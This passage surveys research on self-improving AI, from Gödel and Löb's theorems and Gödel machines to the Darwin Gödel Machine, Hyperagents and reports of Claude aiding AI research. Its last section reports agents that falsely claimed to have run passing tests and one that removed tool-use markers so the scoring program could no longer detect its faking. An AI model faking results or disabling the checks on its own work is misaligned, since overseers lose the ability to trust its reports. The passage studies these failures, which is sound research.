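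The theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a program can derive theorems. A system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. For any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove this sentence". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, and would contradict itself. F therefore does not prove G, so G is true. Lucas reasoned that if his own mathematical ability were equivalent to some F, he could see that its G was true although F could not prove it. He concluded that he must be able to do something F cannot, and that the same holds for any other program.

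The standard rebuttal, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1960, is that the reasoning only establishes

if F is consistent, then G

and F can prove that too. To assert G outright, one has to know that F is consistent. People may be confident of this for a few simple axioms, but not for a system large enough to produce everything a mathematician would ever accept. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that seemed to him self-evident, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them. People's beliefs may well be inconsistent, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them.

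The philosopher Paul Benacerraf added in 1967 that a person might be equivalent to some program without being able to find out which one. The argument still shows only a limit that applies equally to people and machines. A consistent reasoner that works by fixed rules can have a complete description of its own program, but it cannot use those rules to prove that the program will never produce a contradiction.

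Penrose went on to argue that physics must contain something no computer could simulate. According to *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata*, he reasoned that known physics amounts to a formal system and that the mind can go beyond any formal system, so a physics that includes the mind must be new. The paper disagrees and suggests that a quantum automaton of Albert's kind already does something similar to what Gödel did, though it describes this argument as plausible and far from rigorous. *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2018) cautions that Gödel's theorem applies to formal systems, not physical objects, so it does not directly explain why quantum measurements have uncertain outcomes.

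### Quantum theories of the mind

Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed in the 1990s that the new physics operates in microtubules. These are tiny tubes inside cells, built from a protein called tubulin, that help a cell keep its shape and transport material. On their theory, large numbers of tubulin molecules enter a superposition of two arrangements, gravity ends the superposition after a time, and each such event is a moment of consciousness. The time is roughly

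t ≈ ħ/E

where ħ is a constant of quantum physics (about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds) and E is a gravitational energy that depends on how much mass differs in position between the two arrangements. For one event every 25 milliseconds, which matches a well-known brain rhythm, E would be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. Hameroff and Penrose estimated that this would take some 20 billion tubulin molecules.

A superposition this large would have to survive for 25 milliseconds in warm, wet tissue. Each time a water molecule or a charged atom interacts with it, some information about the arrangement leaks into the surroundings, and the superposition soon behaves like an ordinary mixture of possibilities, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds, and one in a microtubule about 10⁻¹³ seconds.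 The neural processes relevant to thought take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the longer-lived superposition would last only about a ten-billionth as long as the fastest of them.

Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had calculated the lifetime of a superposition whose two arrangements were 24 nanometres apart, much further than their theory requires. They also objected that his formula made superpositions last longer as the temperature rose, the opposite of what physicists expect. They estimated a lifetime of 10 to 100 microseconds, and thought that ordered water and layers of charge around the microtubule might extend it to between 10 and 100 milliseconds.

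They were right to ask for a calculation that fitted their theory, but their revised estimate is still at least 250 times too short, and they made up the difference by assuming shielding that nobody had shown to work in a living neuron. In 2020 Sandro Donadi and colleagues tested the idea that gravity ends superpositions by looking in an underground laboratory for the faint radiation that the simplest version of the idea predicts. Their results ruled out that version, but not versions that produce no radiation.

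More recent experiments have made microtubules more interesting but have not shown that they use quantum effects to compute. In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that tubulin assembled into microtubules re-emits a larger share of the ultraviolet light it absorbs than separate tubulin does. This is consistent with superradiance, a quantum effect in which many molecules emit light together. But the experiment measured how protein in a laboratory sample emits light, and did not show that a superposition can last 25 milliseconds and influence a neuron.

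In the same year, Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats a drug that binds to microtubules, then an anaesthetic gas. The treated rats took over a minute longer to lose consciousness. This is some evidence that the anaesthetic acts partly on microtubules, as the theory predicts. But the experiment did not measure any quantum state, and a drug that stabilizes microtubules could affect neurons in ordinary chemical ways.

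If Penrose and Hameroff are right, a digital computer could never fully reproduce a human mind, and nobody could copy the exact state of a brain in the middle of a thought. But people could still understand the brain's design. They could learn how microtubules work, how neurons connect and which changes would improve memory.

### Weights, running states and quantum computers

In a digital network, the architecture and weights are classical data. A typical memory cell represents a bit with tens of thousands of electrons, and the circuit only has to distinguish high charge from low, so small quantum fluctuations do not change the reading. A stray particle occasionally flips a bit, but many servers store extra check bits that let them find and correct such errors. A short digital fingerprint of the file will almost certainly reveal any difference between a copy and the original. Computers can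 therefore routinely make exact copies of 8 billion weights.

Breuer's theorem applies to any system with parts, including a digital network. No part of the network's running state can hold a record that distinguishes every possible state of the whole. But an operator can save an exact record of the network to a disk outside it, as a laptop saves its memory when it hibernates. If the disk is counted as part of the system, the theorem applies to that larger system, and the record of the network is still exact.

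Such a record describes a past state, but this seldom matters for the weights. A record of the weights made yesterday is still correct if no training has happened since. A system that learns continuously would have to pause or save a snapshot before studying itself, as databases do when they make backups while in use.

Quantum computers also have designs that people can write down. A quantum program is a list of operations on numbered qubits, such as "put qubit 1 into an equal superposition, then flip qubit 2 if qubit 1 is 1". If both qubits start as 0, these two steps produce the state |0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩, apart from a constant factor. Nobody can copy this state without knowing what it is, but anyone with the program can prepare it again. Describing a general state of 300 qubits would take a list of 2³⁰⁰ numbers, while the program that prepares a particular state may fit on a page.

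One could try to store the program in qubits, so that the no-cloning theorem would prevent anyone from copying it. In 1997 Michael Nielsen and Isaac Chuang showed that this fails for a fixed quantum processor that has to work every time. If two stored programs make the processor carry out different operations, the states that hold them must be perfectly distinguishable, like 0 and 1. A machine built to copy those states could then copy the programs without error.

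Rerunning a program does not always recover a lost state. If the program makes measurements, their random outcomes may differ the second time, and if it received qubits from outside in an unknown state, nobody knows how to prepare them again. Both problems concern the running state. A system would lack a copyable description of its design only if it kept part of that design in superpositions it could not prepare again, such as by storing what it learned as qubits received from outside. A designer who wanted the system to inspect and revise itself could avoid this by storing what it learned as ordinary numbers.

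## Changing oneself only after proving the change is an improvement

A system that can read, copy and rewrite its own program still has to decide which changes to accept. The most cautious policy is to accept a change only after proving that it is an improvement. A proof can cover every case, including those that no one has tested. In *Gödel Machines*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that follows this policy. He named it after Kurt Gödel, whose self-referring sentences inspired it.

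### How a Gödel machine works

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program, even a poor one. The other searches for proofs. The machine can rewrite any part of both. Its goal is a formula called its utility, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life.

The proof searcher contains a list of axioms. Some describe the hardware, for example that the machine moves on to the next instruction unless the current one is a jump. Others specify the resources each operation uses, the events that count as reward, what the builders know about the machine's surroundings, and the usual rules of arithmetic and probability. The axioms also give the complete text of the initial software, including the axioms themselves. This self-reference is possible because a program can print its own text, as a quine does.

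The searcher tries short programs that write proofs. Each program can add an axiom to its proof or apply a rule of logic to earlier lines, and its instructions allow only valid steps. It can also read part of the machine's memory and add what it finds as a fact. This fails for values that change during the reading, such as the marker for the current instruction, though the machine can sometimes work out these values by analysing its own code.

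A proof-writing program can also propose a replacement for any or all of the machine's software, including the proof searcher. The machine adopts the replacement only if the proof ends with what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

Here u is the utility. The time t is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes time. If the machine finishes checking before t, it waits until t passes, then runs the replacement. "Do not switch" means continuing with the present software, which would keep looking for something better.

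The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility, only which is larger. Suppose a change would make part of the proof searcher run twice as fast and would take a second to install. If the machine has years of life ahead, it might easily prove that the change is worth a second, whatever the exact rewards. A small change may be easier to justify than a complete rewrite. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. The machine can prove that it should leave now and plan the details of the route later.

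### What the optimality theorem claims

Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, every change the machine makes after proving it an improvement is "globally optimal". Here that means only that the machine has proved switching now is better than continuing to search, counting any replacement it would have found later. If today's replacement has an expected utility of 12 and further searching would lead to 11, switching is optimal in this sense, even if a program worth 50 exists that the search would never find. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a change it can prove useful.

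The proof accounts for later changes, because the utility of switching depends on everything the new software will do, including how it will rewrite itself. A replacement that earned more reward tomorrow but ruined the machine next year would fail the test. The machine can replace its utility function, but only if the result scores higher under the old one.

Consistent axioms can still be false. If a robot takes as an axiom that its battery lasts ten hours when it really lasts two, it may prove that a disastrous change is an improvement. The utility function also has to capture what the builders wanted. Schmidhuber says a realistic machine should allow for faulty hardware and treat its theorems as true only with some probability, which gives up much of the certainty that makes proof attractive.

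### Why nobody has built a practical version

One obstacle is the length of the search. Schmidhuber's searcher divides its time according to a starting probability for each proof-writing program. If the programming language has K instructions, a program w of length l might get the probability

P(w) = 1/Kˡ

and the search then takes at most about 1/P(w) times as long as running w alone. This factor stays the same however hard the problem is, which is why Schmidhuber calls the method optimal in its order of complexity. But in a language with 64 instructions, the factor for a program 20 instructions long is about 10³⁶. If that program needed a millionth of a second by itself, finding it could take more than 10²² years. The machine may replace its searcher with a faster one, but it first has to find a proof with the slow one. Software that has learned which proofs tend to work could shorten the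 search greatly.

Specifying what the machine should prove is harder. Nobody can write axioms for the people who will ask a language model for advice next year, as a programmer can for the rules of chess, so nobody can state formally what would count as an improvement in the advice. Formal proof also takes a lot of work even when the goal is clear. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that the core of a small operating system met its specification. The core had about 8,700 lines of code and the proof about 200,000, and the project took roughly 20 person-years.

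Even with unlimited computing power, the Gödel machine would miss some improvements. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements can't be proved from its axioms, and these may include statements that a change is useful. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much either if no proof exists, but people constantly adopt changes that they have tried and could not prove beneficial. Zhang and colleagues argue that their self-simulating programs are formally equivalent to Gödel machines. They also conclude that no general method can decide whether a change is an improvement, as Rice's theorem would lead one to expect. They report that practical systems have replaced proofs with tests.

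### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Proving that a change is an improvement is harder when the new version will also act on proofs, because the old version must then determine whether those proofs are trustworthy. Two theorems limit what it can prove about that.

Let T be a formal system that includes basic arithmetic. Write T ⊢ A for "T proves A", and □A for the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "T proves A". Since a system that proves 0 = 1 is inconsistent, ¬□(0 = 1) amounts to the statement that T is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is

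if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□(0 = 1)

No consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. This follows from the reply to Lucas. T can prove that if T is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. If T could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove its Gödel sentence, which no consistent T can do.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a related theorem about any single statement A:

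if T ⊢ (□A → A), then T ⊢ A

The formula □A → A means that if T proves A, then A is true. Löb's theorem shows that T can prove this formula only for statements A that it can already prove, even though the formula amounts only to trusting T's own proofs.

A short proof uses Gödel's theorem. Suppose T proves □A → A, and make a new system by adding "A is false" to T. The new system can prove that T does not prove A, because otherwise A would be true. But if T does not prove A, then adding "A is false" to T causes no contradiction. The new system has therefore proved its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. This means "A is false" contradicts T, so T proves A.

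### A parent, a successor and one action

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) applied this to machines that build other machines. They wanted an agent that would approve building a very similar agent with similar goals, which could approve another, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward design ran into a problem they called the Löbian obstacle.

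Suppose a machine controls a dam and takes an action only if T proves that the action will not flood the town. It is considering whether to hand control to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same T. Let b mean "the successor opens the gate tomorrow" and G mean "the town stays dry". By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove

b → □(b → G)

because the successor opens the gate only after finding a proof that opening it is safe. To approve the successor, the parent has to prove b → G. It could do so if it could also prove

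□(b → G) → (b → G)

which means that if T proves opening the gate is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it already proves b → G. Knowing that the successor will check the action therefore doesn't help the parent, which has to find its own proof that opening the gate is safe.

The parent might be able to prove a single action safe in advance. But a successor that adjusts the gate every hour for ten years will make 87,600 decisions, many of them in weather the parent cannot foresee. To prove every possible decision safe in advance, the parent would have to do the successor's thinking itself, which would leave little reason to build the successor.

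The result is strange because the parent would open the gate itself if it found the same proof. The parent acts on T's proofs but cannot prove that doing so is safe, so it must reject even an exact copy of itself. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) note in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* that this obstacle can prevent an agent from justifying even obviously safe rewrites.

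The need for general trust grows as successors become more capable. A chess player who could predict every move of a stronger program could play as well as the program, so someone who builds such a program has to rely on general reasons for expecting it to win. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this research took place, calls reliable reasoning about smarter future versions of oneself "Vingean reflection". Löb's theorem rules out one of the most natural general reasons for trusting a successor, that it acts only on sound proofs.

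It is unclear how badly this affects a Gödel machine, whose target theorem compares the new software with the old. If the machine can prove that a replacement will take the same useful actions sooner, it may not need to establish whether the theorems behind those actions are true. A replacement that uses its own proofs to reach different decisions would probably be harder to justify.

### Partial remedies and their costs

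The parent can reason in a stronger theory than its successor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that T₀'s proofs are reliable, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉. After 100 generations, the machine uses T₀ and cannot approve a successor that relies on T₀ or anything stronger. At one rewrite a day, this takes a little over three months. The builders can start with a stronger theory, but each generation still has a weaker theory than the one before, even though the system is supposed to be improving.

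Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed a way to hide this decline. They called it parametric polymorphism, after the programming feature that lets one piece of code handle many types of data. Every generation uses the same written theory, which contains a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. Roughly, the theory lets each generation trust its successor's proofs with κ − 1 in place of κ. Because κ has no fixed value, the written theory doesn't have to change. However, the guarantee is weaker, since it covers only κ steps and κ is unknown. The method gets past the formal obstacle but doesn't explain why a rational agent should trust its own reasoning.

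Giving a system more trust in itself can also cause errors. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day, and skips a day if it can prove that a later version of itself will press it. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's will either press the button or have a proof that a later version will. If it trusts that proof, it concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox, and they show that naive approaches in their model lead either to this error or to the Löbian obstacle.

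The difficulty also affects real systems, which can examine proofs only up to some length. For any particular limit, T can prove that its own proofs within that limit are reliable, so a parent could approve a successor that uses only those. But a bounded version of Löb's theorem rules out a single argument that would cover every limit. The parent therefore has to prove reliability again whenever the limit rises, which takes more work the longer the allowed proofs are.

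The bounded theorem is more useful for coordination. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. Let C mean "both cooperate". A proof of C would make both cooperate, so T proves □C → C, and by Löb's theorem T proves C. With enough time to search, both programs find a suitable proof and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different ways. An old version and its replacement might use this to agree on a handover. But the proof would show only that they will cooperate on the handover, not that the replacement will reason well about anything else.

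Another approach gives up proof in favour of probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes more. It works like a betting market whose prices leave no efficient trader a way to make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. If Pₙ(A) is the probability it gives statement A on day n, and m is a later day, then in the long run, roughly,

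Pₙ(A | Pₘ(A) ≥ 0.9) ≥ 0.9

So if the current version assumes that its later self will be at least 90 per cent confident of A, it becomes about that confident itself. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the later version's confidence is good evidence for A but not a proof. However, the guarantee holds only in the limit and doesn't specify when the trust becomes reliable. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Finally, the guarantee covers only beliefs, but a successor also acts, and its actions may affect whether its beliefs come true.

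*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) considers decisions rather than beliefs. According to the paper, Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to probabilistic reasoners, but he did not show that such agents would preserve their own properties. The paper sketches basic preservation results for agents that maximize expected utility. It studies several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning its present situation. These results fill part of the gap Armstrong left, but they are far from a procedure for checking an actual rewrite.

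A simpler way to avoid the obstacle is to leave the part of the system that approves changes permanently fixed. A small proof checker could accept or reject changes to the rest of the system without having to approve another proof checker. Many computers already work somewhat like this, with a small permanent program that checks the digital signature on each software update. The drawback is that the checker never improves, and any mistake in its rule is also permanent.

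### Improvement without proof

Brains evolved without proofs, and engineers improved aircraft for decades by testing them. On this view, the Löbian obstacle limits how certain a system can be about its successors but has little to do with whether they get better. The machine that controls the dam would reject a good successor only because its rule requires proof.

Schaul (2024) argues in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* that a closed system, which gets no new information from outside, can master any desired skill if it has informative feedback that matches what its builders want, sufficiently broad experience and enough computing power. In his example, an agent tries to prove mathematical theorems and gets a reward whenever a checking program accepts a proof. It might learn to break hard theorems into reusable steps and one day prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved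 problem. The program checks the agent's mathematics, but Schaul does not require a proof that each change to the agent itself is an improvement.

Schaul's paper is a position paper and reports no experiments. His feedback condition is hard to meet because, although feedback can correct a learner's behaviour, nothing in a closed system would correct the feedback itself. Requiring proof would not remove this problem, since a Gödel machine with a badly chosen utility function would prove that harmful changes were improvements.

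The case for requiring proof is stronger when a system makes many changes and cannot undo its mistakes. If each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an irreparable fault, a system has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rewrites without one. Evolving populations survive far worse odds because a harmful mutation usually dies with its carrier while the rest of the population lives on. A single system that overwrites itself has no other copies to fall back on. If it keeps old versions and notices its faults, it will lose only time to most mistakes. The dangerous mistakes are those that damage its ability to notice faults or restore a backup, so a proof would be most useful for changes that could affect those abilities.

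Some harmful changes also look like improvements on every current measure. In 2025 Charles Wang and colleagues described a tension between raising utility and remaining able to learn. It depends on a system's capacity, which is roughly the largest number of examples it could fit whatever the right answers were. For capacity d and m training examples, a standard guarantee says that the error rate on new cases exceeds the error rate in training by no more than about

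√(d/m)

leaving out constants and smaller terms. With 10,000 examples and a capacity of 100, this is 0.1. If the system redesigns itself and its capacity rises to 10,000, its training score may improve, but the bound rises to 1 and guarantees nothing. Wang and colleagues proved that guarantees of this kind survive self-modification only if a fixed limit applies to the capacity of every version the system could reach. They proposed accepting a change only if it improves results on separate test data by a clear margin and keeps capacity below a limit that depends on the amount of data.

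Learning can still succeed without the guarantee. The bound covers the worst case, and large neural networks often do well on new examples even though they have enough capacity to memorize their training data. A system that required the guarantee would therefore have to reject many of the networks that work best today.

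## Changing oneself by trial and measurement

A system can try a change, measure the result and keep the change if the result is better, without first proving that it is an improvement. This procedure requires no understanding of why a change works, and the changes may even be random.

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski filled twelve flasks with the same strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. Researchers have moved a small sample of each population to fresh food almost every day since. The mutations are random copying errors, and a bacterium has no representation of its genes that could guide them. After 50,000 generations, the bacteria grew about 70 per cent faster than their ancestor when the two competed. In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues reported that the gains had become smaller over time, but that a curve with no upper limit fitted the data better than one that levelled off. Several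 populations also evolved higher mutation rates, so selection had changed the process that produces mutations, even though the bacteria have no representation of that process either.

After about 31,500 generations, one population began to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the flasks all along. When the researchers restarted evolution from samples they had frozen every 500 generations, the ability reappeared only in bacteria from later samples, which suggests that an earlier mutation had made it more likely. A process that kept only changes with an immediate, visible benefit might have discarded that mutation.

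The optimizer that trains a neural network adjusts each weight without any representation of what that weight is for, though its adjustments aren't random. This process still produced the modular-addition network's method, which nobody had designed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and some Python code. The code gives the model its instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. The agent can rewrite this code but not the model.

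The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few offspring, but leaving every agent some chance. The parent studies the records of its attempts at a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature, and writes it into a copy of its own code. The new agent then attempts ten tasks from the benchmark, and more if it does well. An agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

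After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. An OpenAI audit published in February 2026 found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems in training, and that many of the hardest problems had tests that reject correct solutions. Scores on this benchmark are therefore a poor measure of coding ability. The rise is still informative, because the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same faulty tests, so most of the difference must come from changes to the agent's code.

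The agents added features that a human engineer might well have thought of. These let them replace a single piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file, and make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. The features also helped other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19 per cent of a set of tasks with the original code, no better than the older model had, and 59.5 per cent with the evolved code. This suggests that the original code was limiting its performance.

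Two control experiments support the design. When the original agent did all the editing, the gains soon tapered off, so the later agents were probably better at making improvements as well as at fixing bugs. When the system kept only its latest version, one bad change made later progress harder. The score fell at two steps in the best agent's ancestry. Similarly, the bacteria that came to eat citrate needed an earlier mutation.

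But most of what makes the agent intelligent did not change. The model, which does all the reading and reasoning, was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in every round on SWE-bench. The system also could not change its benchmark, the rules for choosing parents or the procedure that turned failures into proposals. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's abilities limit what the system can achieve. They suggest a later version could rewrite its own training program, but did not try this. A single run on SWE-bench already took about two weeks.

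### Choosing better parents and better editors

An agent that scores well does not necessarily produce descendants that score well. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, therefore evaluates agents by their whole line of descent. If agent A solves 50 per cent of the tasks and its descendants average 45, while agent B solves 40 per cent and its descendants average 55, the machine ranks B higher. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure as an approximation to the Gödel-machine ideal. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system with access to the measure's true value could simulate a Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has tested so far.

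Practice at a task may not make an agent better at improving itself. Practice at fixing bugs may help an agent rewrite its own code, since both are programming, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would be no better at editing itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore combined the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements in one program, and let the program edit both. They tested it on predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper, and on writing the reward that trains a simulated robot to raise its body as high as possible. The scores below are medians from five runs on new test tasks, multiplied by 100.

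| System | Paper review | Robot reward |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 6.0 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0 | 0 |
| The same, adapted by hand to these tasks | 59.0 | 34.8 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improving part | 0 | 21.3 |
| Hyperagents | 71.0 | 37.2 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 63.0 | 34.8 |

The improvement in paper review looks larger than it is. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and random guessing would get half of them right. The difference between hyperagents and the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant. Still, the program matched what people had achieved by adapting the older system to each task.

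Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the improving part had learned something general. They took it from hyperagents that had practised on papers and robots, stopped it from changing further, and gave it 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The original improving part typically made no progress, while the transferred one produced much better graders. The transferred part had acquired a memory of earlier attempts and a way of tracking performance, which are useful whatever the task. This result is better evidence for recursive improvement than the Darwin Gödel Machine provided, although part of the gain may again have come from learning the answer format. The underlying models and the tests were still fixed, and the researchers say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

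In November 2026, Ren, Rong and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, who devised the Gödel machine, removed the benchmark from the self-improvement loop. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent looked for weaknesses in its own source code and proposed several separate improvements. It built each one into a separate copy of the program, compared the copies to see which features worked together, duplicated each other or clashed, and wrote a new version that combined the compatible ones. Automatic checks confirmed only that the new version ran and could use its tools.

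The researchers tested the agent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, but the agent never saw these scores while it was improving. Its score rose from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent, compared with 86.7 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 88.3 for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The new method's score is lower than theirs by only one or two tasks. It took about a ninth as long as the Darwin Gödel Machine and a third as long as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. When the researchers removed the check that each program worked, performance collapsed.

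The experiment shows that an agent can sometimes choose good changes to its code by reading the code, without trying the result on tasks. It doesn't quite show improvement without an evaluator, because the language model had learned what good software looks like from a great deal of human code and feedback. It was probably applying standards that other people's tests had helped to form.

### Changing weights and speeding up training

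These systems all leave the model's weights unchanged. SEAL, which Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues released in 2025, lets a model help change them. The model reads a passage and writes study notes that restate the facts and add their implications. An optimizer trains the weights on the notes, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing the text. A further round of training teaches the model to write the kind of notes that led to good answers.

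A model with 7 billion weights answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before any update and 33.5 per cent after training on the passage alone. Training with the first notes it wrote raised this to 39.7 per cent. After two rounds of learning how to write notes, it reached 47.0 per cent, slightly more than with notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. The model's choice of what to study therefore made a real difference, although in Koch's terms the update was at most reflexive about the lesson and blind about the weights. Later updates also tended to damage what the model had learned from earlier ones.

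AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in the same year, improves programs whose quality a computer can measure. Versions of Google's Gemini model propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become the starting point for further proposals. One of its tasks was to speed up an operation used in training Gemini itself. AlphaEvolve made the operation 23 per cent faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

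Gemini thus helped to speed up the training of later versions of Gemini. But the overall gain was small because the operation took up only about a twentieth of the training time. Faster training also doesn't make a model more intelligent by itself, though a company can use the time it saves for more training or more experiments.

### AI systems that help to build their successors

A model can also contribute to recursive improvement without editing itself, by doing the work of the engineers and researchers who build the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026. In March, 130 research staff estimated how much more they produced with the help of Anthropic's best model. The median estimate was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was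 somewhat lower.

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test, which is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model without changing what the program does. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The results are useful for comparing models, but Anthropic warns that they do not mean real training would become 52 times faster, because the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting program is. The test suits trial and measurement unusually well, since the computer can time each attempt and check that the answer is still correct.

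In another study, Claude agents worked on a more open problem, which was how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The lowest reference point was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the highest was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The researchers measured how much of this gap a method closed:

(score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the reference points in about a week, and the agents closed 97 per cent. If the reference points were 60 and 80 per cent, for example, the researchers would have scored 64.6 per cent and the agents 79.4 per cent.

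The agents designed all their own experiments, but they worked for 800 hours in total, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The agents' result also did not carry over well to models of the size Anthropic sells. The study shows that, at least on a small scale, agents can search effectively for a better method once people have decided how to measure improvement.

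Anthropic also looked for signs that Claude could judge what to do next. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, up from 51 per cent for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 per cent of the time.

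In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the underlying ratings, so the index depends partly on Claude's judgement of its own work.

None of this means that progress itself has sped up by the same amount. Anthropic has also reported that it found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. The two findings are compatible because speeding up one part of a process leaves the other parts as slow as before. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

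1 / (1 − p + p/s)

a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose half of a research project is work that Claude makes four times faster, and the other half is waiting for large training runs to finish. The project then goes only 1.6 times faster, and even an infinitely fast Claude could not make it more than twice as fast. Anthropic found that once Claude was producing so much code, the time people needed to review it became a new bottleneck.

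Outside tests also suggest that current agents can do the engineering for a research project more easily than they can reach a conclusion that experts accept. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published two case studies in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on research questions from papers that had not yet appeared. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show why a measure of completed work can overstate how much research an agent has done.

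Whether such help leads to runaway improvement depends on how strongly each gain feeds back into the next. Suppose a 10 per cent gain in a system's research ability leads to work that produces a further gain r times as large, and so on. The total, in per cent, is roughly

10(1 + r + r² + …) = 10 / (1 − r)

if r is less than 1. With r at 0.5, the original 10 per cent eventually becomes 20. With r at 0.9, it becomes 100. Only if r stays at 1 or above does the process have no limit. Anthropic's figures show that Claude does a growing share of the work, but they don't measure r, which may also fall as the easier improvements run out.

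### What limits these loops

A loop of trial and measurement can improve only what it measures. Even a test that measures the right thing can give misleading scores if it is too small. The best Polyglot agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment scored 38 per cent on the 50 tasks that guided its evolution but 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both. Part of the apparent gain was therefore specific to those 50 tasks. If an agent's true success rate is 30 per cent, its score on 50 tasks will typically be off by about 6 points, and choosing the best of many agents favours those whose scores were raised by luck.

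An agent may also raise its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that their agents sometimes claimed to have run a test and seen it pass when they had not run anything. They set the system to remove this fault. The agent's code recorded special markers whenever it really used a tool, and the scoring program treated those markers in the model's own writing as a sign of faking. One agent got a perfect score after two changes because it had removed the markers, so the scoring program could no longer detect the faking, which continued. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 and had really reduced the fault.

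The researchers had hidden the scoring program from the agents and told them to leave the markers alone. The agents cheated more often when they could see how the scoring worked. This is a problem for a system meant to understand itself, because understanding its evaluator makes the evaluator easier to fool. The case was easy to discover because people could read the code. They might not have noticed a similar change spread across billions of weights.

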